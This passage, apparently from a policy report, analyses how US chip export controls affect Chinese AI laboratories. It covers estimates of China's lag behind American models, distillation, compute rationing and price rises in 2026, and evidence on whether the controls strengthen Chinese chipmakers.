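K3 had practically caught up for companies choosing a model to write web pages. American officials mostly justify the controls by citing cyber attacks and weapons, and the results on hard tasks are more relevant to those concerns.

#### Where to start counting

The estimated lag depends on which American model a Chinese model is compared with, because their scores rarely match exactly. K2.6 scored 151.6 points in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150 in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). The lag is five months counting from Gemini and more than eight counting from GPT-5. Epoch's description of its four-month average has the same ambiguity, because it compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

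Another way to measure the gap is by how long Chinese laboratories took to pass a particular American model. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 on Epoch's index in April 2025. Moonshot's K2.5 passed it nine months later, in January 2026, and K2.6 took just over eight months to pass GPT-5. Both lags are closer to CAISI's eight months than to Epoch's four. But the scores are uncertain, and Epoch's range for K2.6, from 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap in scores.

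Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. Anthropic's employees were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public had no comparable model until Fable 5 in June. scaling01 estimates that Mythos would score about 161 on Epoch's index, over five points above K3's score in July. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, but scaling01 believes that American companies spend longer on safety testing, and this difference could hide about a month of the American lead.

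### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of the controls, we would need to know what the lag would have been without them. Comparing the lag before and after October 2022 would be a start, but Epoch's figures begin in 2023. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first broad rules, and the race that followed would have changed the lag even without the controls.

October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security closed the loophole for the A800 and H800, is a better date to test. The lag seems to have shrunk since then, though it should have grown if the tighter thresholds had been decisive. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones, after two years of narrowing, and UK AISI's cyber results show the gap narrowing further in 2026.

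The shorter lag is only weak evidence against the controls. Chinese companies kept the H800s they had bought, imported about a million H20s in 2024 and rented better chips abroad, so the 2023 rule reduced their compute less than it was meant to. Progress also sped up in both countries, which shortens the lag even if China's relative position doesn't improve. A moderate acceleration could explain the fall of about a third in the cyber lag.

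A stable lag would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose Chinese laboratories are as good as American ones and would catch up if they had as many chips. If the controls keep them at a fixed fraction of American compute, they stay a fixed number of months behind. Alternatively, suppose chips hardly matter, and Chinese laboratories trail because they wait to see what works in America and need about seven months to copy it. The measured lag would be the same in both cases, but lifting the controls would remove it only in the first.

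We can put rough limits on how much lag the controls cause. At the growth rates used earlier, Parrack's compute ratio of 3.5 to 1 between leading laboratories would alone produce a lag of 4.7 months. If the Chinese laboratory could have afforded no more chips even without controls, the controls caused none of that lag. If it would have had twice as many, they caused 2.6 months of it, and if it would have matched the American laboratory, they caused all 4.7. The middle case seems most likely for a rich company like Alibaba. A start-up might have gained less without controls, because it had less money to spend.

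### Europe, with no limit on chips

European companies can buy any chip Nvidia sells, but they also trail American companies. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025 by one of Europe's leading laboratories, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek's R1 had scored in January. Anthropic had come within a point of Mistral's score in October 2024, so Mistral was more than six months behind Anthropic, about as far as the average Chinese model.

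A laboratory can fall half a year behind without any export controls. scaling01 argues that Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no real interest in doing so. If that is right, how advanced a country's models are depends first on how hard its companies try to build leading ones, and only then on whether they can get chips.

The controls may still have an effect on China. Chinese laboratories were ahead of Mistral despite having worse access to chips, so they must have had other advantages, and with the same access as American laboratories they might have matched them. One model from one company is also weak evidence about Europe as a whole.

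Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, Alibaba is far richer, and Moonshot used many chips abroad. Yet the three Chinese laboratories' best models of April 2026 were within two points of each other on Epoch's index. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max 150.2 and Moonshot's K2.6 151.6. The scores should have been further apart if chips or money alone determined them. They may be close partly because methods spread quickly between laboratories and because the laboratories learn from the same American models.

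### Money, talent and distillation

Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital together restrict the compute of Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. These two causes are hard to separate. If Moonshot really was prepared to pay 4.5 times the American rate for Blackwell servers in Qingyang, its budget would buy less than a quarter of the chips it would at the American rate. The shortage then looks like a lack of money, although the controls caused the high price.

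People who run Chinese laboratories mostly blame the gap on limited access to chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2026 that China trailed by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). In January, leading figures at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu had warned that China had little chance of catching up, and they too cited chip controls (Semafor, 2026, *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening*). Alibaba's Lin said that American companies were putting "massive compute" into research on the next generation of models while Chinese laboratories were "relatively stretched thin" (quoted in Egypt Independent).

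Their testimony is useful because they know how many of their experiments have to wait for chips, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. One analyst told Semafor that the speakers in January may have been lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips, and a founder would rather blame his equipment than his staff. Triolo thinks the controls backfire, so he has no obvious reason to make them look effective. But he also told Egypt Independent that Chinese AI developers "can't get the volume" from domestic chipmakers, partly because of American restrictions.

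If compute were all that mattered, some Chinese models would be much further behind. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 operations in training and Moonshot's K2.5 used only 5.8 × 10^24, about 86 times less. At the growth rates used above, that ratio would mean a lag of about 17 months, but K2.5 passed Grok 4's score in less than seven. Epoch labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, and xAI may have used its compute badly. Still, Moonshot must have made up for most of its shortage in some other way.

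In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They think distillation deserves the most attention. If they are right, the measured lag understates how far behind Chinese laboratories would be on their own, and the controls may be having more effect than the lag suggests.

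Anthropic goes further and calls the controls "incredibly successful". It says Chinese models are close only because of the laboratories' talent, their use of loopholes and their large-scale distillation attacks. Anthropic competes with these laboratories. Its argument is also difficult to test, because it would treat a large lag as evidence that the controls work and a small one only as evidence that China got around them. The argument would be more convincing if it included an estimate of how many months each factor takes off the lag.

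There is some indirect evidence that Chinese laboratories distil American models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the fastest Chinese laboratories have improved more quickly than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. scaling01 suggests that large-scale distillation may have begun then, but calls this a poor way to date it. Catching up may be easier than leading, and the skills in that index are easy to train for. The Decoder argues that K3's weak cyber results also support the accusations of distillation, because a distilled model can copy only what the original demonstrates, and American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks. But a laboratory that put little effort into cyber skills would get the same results.

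More direct evidence came in October 2026, when the news site The Information reported that K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). If the report is correct, the lag is short partly because Chinese developers have access to American models, which chip controls do not restrict.

### The forecast of nine months

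In late November 2026, several outlets reported that the lag could grow to nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) linked that figure to export controls, Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) traced it to The Information, which reported on internal discussions at DeepSeek in October. DeepSeek researchers thought the lag might grow to nine months, from three to six, if American companies shut off distillation completely.

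The nine-month figure was originally an estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. The DeepSeek researchers made it weeks before the Bureau announced its rule on renting chips abroad, so it isn't a forecast of that rule's effect. They may know better than anyone how much their models depend on American outputs, but the figure reached the public third-hand and without a method. It also assumes that distillation is stopped completely, which is a lot to assume. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September, and Chinese researchers say the newest American models mark their text with a statistical fingerprint and give worse answers to suspicious accounts. Someone with enough accounts that don't look suspicious may still be able to distill the models. The lag before any such crackdown is also uncertain. By CAISI's measure it was already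 eight months in April, so nine months would be little change.

There are early signs of a delay. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter partly attributed the delay to better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule on overseas chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can explain little of the original delay. New models are also often late for ordinary reasons. On 23 November, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models three or four times its size.

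Moonshot has more to lose from the new rule. Most of its Nvidia chips were in data centres outside China, according to Parekh, and it has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The average age of a company's newest model is half the time between releases, so moving from six months to a year would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the American leaders at release as before. China's lag would grow by less if Alibaba or DeepSeek released strong models in between.

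The estimate could be too low, because the DeepSeek researchers considered only distillation, and laboratories may now lose rented chips as well. But a nine-month lag in 2027 would not by itself prove that the new measures had worked. In July, before any of those measures, scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch's index and projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. The trend for Moonshot's models alone pointed to late December, a lag of eight and a half months. Such extrapolations are unreliable. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same method projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027.

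## What scarce chips do to the rest of the AI industry

In 2026 several Chinese AI companies could not serve everyone who wanted to use their models. They closed subscriptions, charged extra during busy hours and raised the price of renting chips. American companies did some of the same things, so export controls explain only part of the scarcity.

### Volume, cost and variety

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim compares a country short of compute to a manufacturer short of production lines. The manufacturer can still make its flagship product, but each unit costs more because its machines are older, and it has no spare line for trying out other products. A rival with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over far more sales. Heim expects a country short of compute likewise to serve fewer users, face higher costs, have fewer leading companies and sell less AI abroad.

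The argument is strongest on volume. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*, reports that China's National Data Administration counted more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from about 100 billion at the start of 2024. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the typical model has 40 billion active parameters, one day of this traffic takes

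140 trillion × 2 × 40 billion = 1.1 × 10^25 operations,

which is slightly more than the whole main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The real figure is probably lower, because many requests go to smaller models and cached text needs little new computation. But even at a tenth of that figure, Chinese users would get through the equivalent of a V4-Pro training run every nine days.

A company with fewer chips can serve fewer customers, so each must cover more of the cost of developing its model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $100 a year to run for each customer. A company with enough chips to serve 10 million customers breaks even in the first year by charging each $200. A company that can serve only one million has to charge $1,100. To break even at $200, it would have to develop its model for $100 million, so a laboratory that cannot serve many people has a strong reason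 to keep development costs low.

Heim's prediction that limited compute would restrict how many companies could stay at the leading edge has held up less well. Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in the same week of July 2026 that Moonshot released K3, according to AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax also released large models that year, and Tencent was still training its Hunyuan series. That makes at least six Chinese companies, about as many as in the United States, although they mostly train with less compute.

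### Counting AI workers

Heim also asks readers to think of AI systems as remote employees. The number a country can employ depends on its compute:

AI workers = compute set aside for running them ÷ compute each one uses.

Suppose the United States sets aside five million chips and China 500,000 of the same quality, and each chip runs ten AI workers. The United States then has 50 million AI workers and China has five million. Heim used a compute ratio of about ten to one, though the chart in the RAND version shows the United States with 77% of the world's compute and China with 12%, which is closer to six to one.

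More efficient inference lets each chip run more AI workers. If Chinese engineers find a way to run 30 on each chip, China has 15 million workers and the American advantage falls from 10 times to 3.3 times. China would need to run 100 on each chip to draw level. If the engineers publish their method and American companies adopt it, the United States has 150 million workers and its advantage returns to 10 times. China still has ten million more workers than before, which may matter more to its economy than the ratio does.

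The workers also have to be equally good. CAISI estimates that GPT-5.5 succeeds about 12 times in 13 on a task that DeepSeek's V4 solves half the time. V4 would need two attempts on average, and GPT-5.5 would need 1.08. If each attempt takes the same amount of computing and someone can tell when the answer is right, ten times as many workers running GPT-5.5 would finish more than 18 times as many of these tasks as the workers running V4. On tasks that both models always solve, they would finish ten times as many.

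Heim's example assumes that both countries have work for all their AI workers. If American companies could find useful jobs for only ten million, the other 40 million would add nothing, and the real advantage would be two to one.

### Rationing in 2026

Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions within days of releasing K3. It said that demand was close to the limits of its capacity and that "our GPUs are feeling it" (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that Moonshot lacked the chips to serve the surge, but he thought this was mainly because it had not foreseen how popular K3 would be. A company with easy access to chips can correct such a mistake faster.

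Zhipu had limited new subscriptions to its coding service because demand outgrew its capacity. It reopened them on 31 July after expanding its data centres (吕, *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*, 2026). By August it had added more than 50,000 Chinese chips, and its developer platform had nearly seven million registered users, two million more than in early July (TechNode, *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million*, 2026). In September Zhipu raised the price of the coding plan's middle tier from 149 to 538 yuan a month ($22 to about $79). The new plan came with a better model and a different system of credits, so part of the increase paid for a better product.

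DeepSeek's prices are harder to interpret because they fell and then rose. When it launched V4 in April, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, 12 times as much as the smaller V4-Flash. The company blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Digital Pakistan, and expected the price to fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume in the second half of the year. In May it made a 75% discount permanent, which brought the price to $0.87. *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that by the end of June the company had announced a surcharge for busy hours. In August it raised V4-Pro's price to $3.96 at busy hours and half that at other times. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's reason, "to allocate resources more reasonably".

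We would expect a company with too few chips to charge more at busy hours, since this moves some work to times when chips would otherwise sit idle. But DeepSeek also more than doubled its off-peak price, and it was raising money and preparing to go public. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, attributes price rises across the industry to the search for better returns on growing investments. The chip shortage and the search for returns probably both played a part. DeepSeek had predicted that prices would fall in the second half of the year, but they rose, so Huawei's new chips had at least not ended the scarcity by August.

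Companies that rent out chips also raised their prices. *算力涨价，还会涨多久？* (2026), an article in the state economic newspaper 经济日报, reports that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu increased some cloud prices by more than 30%, and warns that high compute costs could drive weaker AI companies out of the market. In November a Tencent cloud executive said that demand for compute was growing three times faster than supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

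*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced capacity alongside unused older and weaker chips, which suffer from incompatible software and poor scheduling. Location also matters, because cheap electricity is often far from customers. A total in H100-equivalents therefore overstates how much compute a Chinese company can use, and better software could relieve some of the shortage without new chips.

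### What Tencent and Alibaba expect from the November rule

Tencent reported its quarterly results just after the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rule on renting chips abroad. According to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026), Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, saw no effect on its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training the next Hunyuan model would take longer and that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

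Tencent describes almost the reverse of what Heim argues, with its training suffering while its services continue. This is partly because the rule's threshold hinders training more than serving users. Lau also said that Chinese chips could cover inference, particularly for Tencent's smaller, more efficient models. A company that wants to sell access to a huge model like K3 might find it harder to rely on Chinese chips for inference.

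Alibaba expects the new rule to hurt its services. Its AI and cloud revenue grew 53% over the year to the third quarter, to 61 billion yuan ($9.1 billion). Chief executive Eddie Wu said the rule would affect next year's products and suggested that growth could slow to between 30% and 45%, then recover to at least 50% by 2028. After a year at the slower rates, revenue would be 5% to 15% lower than after another year at 53%. This is one of the few estimates of the cost of a control to China's wider AI industry, but it comes from one company, and executives tend to set targets they can beat.

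Alibaba may also scale back its data centre plans until its own chips are ready, according to Sean (2026) in *Alibaba Cloud*. In September it set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032 and announced its first sites in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands, according to Ma (2026) in *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*. A cutback would fit Heim's prediction that a shortage of compute would limit China's ability to sell AI services abroad.

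The loss could grow with time. IFP estimated in October that chips rented abroad could supply about a third of China's compute by the end of 2027, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are already moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). Huawei cannot meet current demand, so orders from the three richest buyers may leave smaller companies with fewer chips.

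### Controls, money or demand

China would probably have had fewer AI chips than the United States even without the controls, because its companies spend much less.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed data-centre capacity of all kinds | 53.7 gigawatts | 31.9 gigawatts | 1.7 |
| Company spending on AI, 2025 | $490 billion | $98 billion | 5 |
| Capital spending of the largest technology companies, 2026 | $650 billion (four companies) | $104 billion (three companies) | 6 |
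| Share of the world's AI venture capital, 2025 | 75% | 5% | 15 |

Most of these figures come from JPMorganChase's report *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). For 2026, Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) gives the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The Chinese figure is a projection for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent from China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026), which is less trustworthy because it is a second-hand summary.

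China's data-centre capacity is more than half of America's, although this includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so buildings and electricity are clearly not what it lacks most. America's lead in spending is larger, at five to one. By the estimates in an earlier section, five American companies owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost eight times China's total of about 1.8 million, which excludes rented chips. Very roughly, then, Chinese companies got two-thirds as much compute per dollar as American ones. This compares one year's spending with chips bought over several years, but it suggests that China's lower spending explains more of the compute gap than how much compute each dollar bought.

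The controls also reduce spending, because a company cannot spend money on chips that nobody will sell it. Alibaba's third-quarter profit rose to 64.4 billion yuan, so if it cuts its building plans now, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. Tencent's capital spending in the same quarter was more than six times its level a year earlier, so it was probably not short of money before, though it may have seen less demand.

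Chinese start-ups, by contrast, depend on investors, and the 15-to-one ratio in venture capital would have left them far behind American start-ups under any export policy. Their access to money has improved, however. MiniMax and Zhipu listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by late April the prices had risen 370% and 700% respectively, according to *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026).

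Weak demand explains more of what happened before 2026 than of the shortage since. In 2024 Chinese cloud companies were cutting prices to win customers, which they are unlikely to have done if they were short of chips. JPMorganChase repeats an estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle, but the estimate comes from a March 2025 article, published before the surge in use. Weak demand at that time may have contributed to the later shortage, because it gave companies less reason to build data centres, which take time to complete.

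Rising prices alone don't prove that the controls are responsible. Amazon's cloud business raised its AI prices in January 2026, and Google's then raised its data transfer charges, before the Chinese companies began raising prices in March, according to DoNews' *从价格战转向价值战，云计算的竞争逻辑变了* (2026). Gordon reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also raised prices and limited use to cope with demand. A worldwide shortage raises prices everywhere, so a gap between Chinese and American prices for the same chip would be better evidence. In the deal for B300 servers in Qingyang, which Moonshot disputes, the price was 4.5 times the American rate. A worldwide shortage can't explain a gap that large, though one deal for a banned chip isn't enough to estimate the average gap.

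### Chinese models on foreign chips

Heavy use of Chinese models abroad seems to contradict the idea that China's AI industry is short of chips. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Chinese models held seven of its top ten places in September 2026, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash first, according to 中财网's *AI算力涨价潮扩散 数据产业规模破6.78万亿* (2026), a brief on a broker's report. Chan told Congress in April that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

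OpenRouter's ranking covers a small and unusual part of the market. The 113 trillion tokens a week that the brief gives as the world total is probably OpenRouter's own traffic, because China alone was processing more than that every day in March. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who compare prices, and many large customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google buy directly from those companies.

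People can also use a Chinese model without using any Chinese compute. A company in California can download Qwen's parameters and run them on Nvidia chips in Virginia. Alibaba gains influence and perhaps future customers, but it supplies no chips and may receive no money. Downloads therefore measure how good and how cheap Chinese models are, and they would stay high even if China had no data centres. But someone who buys tokens directly from DeepSeek uses capacity that DeepSeek must own or rent.

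Moonshot's chip shortage would limit its own sales more than the world's use of K3. The company planned to publish K3's parameters by 27 July, about a week after it paused subscriptions. Anyone with enough chips could then offer the model to the customers Moonshot had turned away. Chan notes that American companies earn money far more directly from the use of their models.

DeepSeek's low prices are a better objection to Heim, who expected less compute to raise costs. Even after the August increase, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens at busy hours for V4-Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. The two models differ in ability, and a price can include a large profit or none, but V4-Pro's design does make it cheap to run. Efficient methods have so far outweighed the higher unit costs that Heim predicted, though they have not given DeepSeek enough capacity to keep the price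 at $0.87.

### Adoption against chip totals

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about building an AI that matches people at everything than about putting AI to work in manufacturing, health care, education and government services. JPMorganChase makes a similar case, pointing out that the spread of new tools mattered at least as much as their invention in the Industrial Revolution. It expects a far cheaper model that is 90% as capable as the best one to win out in most uses, because more companies can afford it and each new use provides data for improving it.

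If they are right, the compute ratio is a poor measure of who benefits from AI. A factory that checks parts with a small model on a cheap chip may gain more than an office that pays for the best model to rewrite emails. Robots and cars can also run small models on their own chips, so using AI in them puts less strain on data centres.

There is less evidence of adoption in factories and public services than of downloads. Chan reports that Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are experimenting with such robots on assembly lines. Government programmes call for AI in hospitals, schools and public offices. These examples show a serious effort, but they don't show how much work AI is doing or whether it raises output. The 1,400-fold growth in daily tokens is stronger evidence of use, and generating those tokens required chips, wherever they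 were located.

The main reply to the adoption argument is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need far more compute than chatbots do. Suppose a chatbot's answer takes 1,000 tokens, while an agent repairing a program uses two million as it searches files, runs tests and corrects its mistakes. China's 140 trillion tokens a day would cover 100 chatbot answers for every person in the country, but only one agent task for every 20 people. DeepSeek's V4 cut the computation per token to 27% of the previous model's on very long texts, but that saving is small compared with a 2,000-fold increase in tokens per task.

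JPMorganChase accepts part of this reply, saying that access to compute may matter even more for running leading models than for training them. Kumar and Sahu think that a shortage of chips, the difficulty of assembling them into clusters and slow links between them still hold back the nationwide spread of DeepSeek's models. They write that a large model's chips can spend up to half their time exchanging data.

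Which side is right depends on which uses of AI turn out to be worth the most. China may already have enough compute to sort documents, answer routine questions or inspect parts, and Tencent's confidence in its Chinese chips supports this. But compute for agents is already short. Zhipu limited subscriptions to its coding plan, a service for agent work, while many of China's weaker chips were idle.

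## Whether the controls strengthen the industry they restrict

Some critics think the controls are building up the industry they were meant to hold back, because Huawei and other Chinese chip firms now have customers, money and experience that they would have lacked if Nvidia had kept selling freely. There is good evidence that Chinese companies have turned to domestic suppliers, but much less evidence that those suppliers have made up for what the controls took away.

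### The argument that the controls backfire

A new chipmaker struggles to find its first big customers while Nvidia's chips are on sale, because its early chips are slower and its software has more faults. Without buyers, it has little money to develop its next chip and gets little feedback on the last one. When Washington blocks Nvidia's sales, companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have to buy Chinese chips instead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made this case in remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026. He said the restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected market where it could expand its scale and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he added, referring to the mobile networks for which Huawei became a leading supplier.

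The argument also applies to software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and adapting their programs to another maker's chips takes a lot of work. While Nvidia's chips were easy to get, few Chinese companies had a reason to do that work. Once they have done it, they can keep using Chinese chips even if the controls end. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin reports that the Chinese government has pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to local chips before release. He expects Chinese firms to eventually sell chips, software and models abroad as a package, and he argues that denying them American chips will only speed this up.

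The best-known version of the argument is that engineers who cannot add more chips learn to get more out of the ones they have. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after DeepSeek released R1, made this argument and concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls may be accelerating China's progress. Once China can make leading chips of its own, it will also have efficient methods to run on them. Triolo adds that lost sales in China leave American chip firms with less money for research.

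Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread, better methods reduce the need for chips, and countries increasingly benefit from spreading AI through their economies. This would make the controls ineffective, but it would not mean that they help China. Chatham House would keep the controls and add limits on who can rent computing power and what users can ask advanced models to do.

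Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest here. In May 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion. In April 2026 he said that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At the Senate hearing in December, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment.

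The efficiency argument is incomplete because even an American laboratory that spends billions of dollars on chips gains from using them better. Anthropic faces no export controls, yet its chief science officer credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Researchers with few chips can also test fewer ideas. DeepSeek's founder called the chip bans his company's main problem, which would be odd if they had helped it on balance. The bans might still help Chinese AI as a whole if laboratories gained more from the methods others published than they lost by having fewer chips. No one has measured whether they do.

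### What happened to suppliers and patents

The best economic evidence concerns an older kind of control, the lists of Chinese companies and institutions that American firms may not freely supply. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, matches 732 Chinese names from three such lists with records of which companies supply which. It then compares American firms that had a listed customer with firms of similar size in the same industry that had none, before and after the listing.

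The American suppliers did more than the rules required. They became 50% to 75% more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared that their goods would reach listed companies. They also formed 60% to 68% fewer new relations with Chinese customers. In the next three years they did not make up for this with new customers at home or in allied countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%. The average firm's share price fell by 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million in value, or about $130 billion for all 156 firms.

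The listed Chinese companies replaced their suppliers more easily. They formed more relationships with Chinese firms, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose at foreign companies that already supplied them, especially those in countries allied with the United States. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold chipmaking machines to Chinese customers for years before the Dutch government restricted the trade.

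These results support part of the backfire argument, but Crosignani and colleagues counted suppliers, not the quality of what they sold. If Huawei replaces one American chip supplier with one Chinese supplier, the count stays the same, even if the new chips are half as fast and cost more. The study also mostly covers the years before the October 2022 rules. When a control applies to one company, its competitors can still buy, and foreign suppliers can often still sell to it. The later rules cover all of China and many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so replacements are harder to find.

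The evidence on harm to American firms is also incomplete. The firms' capital spending did not fall significantly, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that long-term investment opportunities had not changed much. But Triolo's argument is about research budgets, which they did not test.

Patent studies measure innovation more directly, and their results are mixed. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 article in *Management Science* by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that American controls unintentionally encouraged Chinese innovation that relies less on American technology. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent applications in restricted fields with those in other fields, before and after the restrictions. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields relative to the others, while applications in China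 by Chinese companies and other foreigners did not fall significantly. But contrary to the backfire argument, the study also suggests that Chinese technology firms filed fewer patents abroad, because losing access to the American market gave them less reason to innovate.

A third study, *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), looks for scientific phrases from Chinese patents in research papers and records which countries the papers came from. Growing self-reliance on this measure may not result from the controls. China has been expanding its universities and laboratories for decades, so its inventors would probably have drawn more on Chinese science anyway. A patent also does not show that a factory can mass-produce a product, and mass production is the main problem for Chinese AI chips.

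### Open models and efficiency research

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a quicker response on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. To "fork" a project there is to make your own copy, usually to use or change it. They counted weekly forks of projects related to language models around the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

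Compared with the week before each event, Chinese-associated forks rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, while American-associated forks rose by 0.012, or about one every 83 weeks. The difference was largest around the rules that restricted access to advanced chips.

The controls may not have caused this association. Jin and colleagues did not know where the programmers were, so they counted forks in the first 18 hours of the day as Chinese and the rest as American. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time, so those 18 hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing. But they also cover the whole working day in India, nearly all of it in Europe, and the morning in New York. If forks rose evenly around the clock, the "Chinese" increase would be three times the "American" one simply because it covers three times as many hours. The measured increase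 was 12 times as large, so the method may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

Other events could also have affected the counts. The week before the October 2022 rule overlapped with China's National Day holiday, and Chinese programmers would have returned to work afterwards anyway. Jin and colleagues also compared these projects with unrelated ones, which should remove much of the holiday's effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and a popular new model leads people to copy related code. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chip factories, so a response to it would not be a response to export controls.

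Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers wrote more papers, relative to American researchers, on ways to save compute, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. But they measured this by subtracting the number of American papers from the number of Chinese ones, and that difference can grow even if neither country changes its priorities. If China publishes 100 papers on compression and the United States 80, and both numbers double, the difference grows from 20 to 40. China's output of AI papers was growing quickly overall, so some of the apparent shift towards efficiency may just reflect that growth.

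A shortage of chips gives laboratories a reason to publish their models, because outsiders can then use their own chips to run and improve them. On one leaderboard, Jin and colleagues compared 189 official Chinese and American models with 1,792 versions that others had adapted from them. The best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals, with the largest gains among small models. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its model therefore benefits from some of the later improvements without using its own compute.

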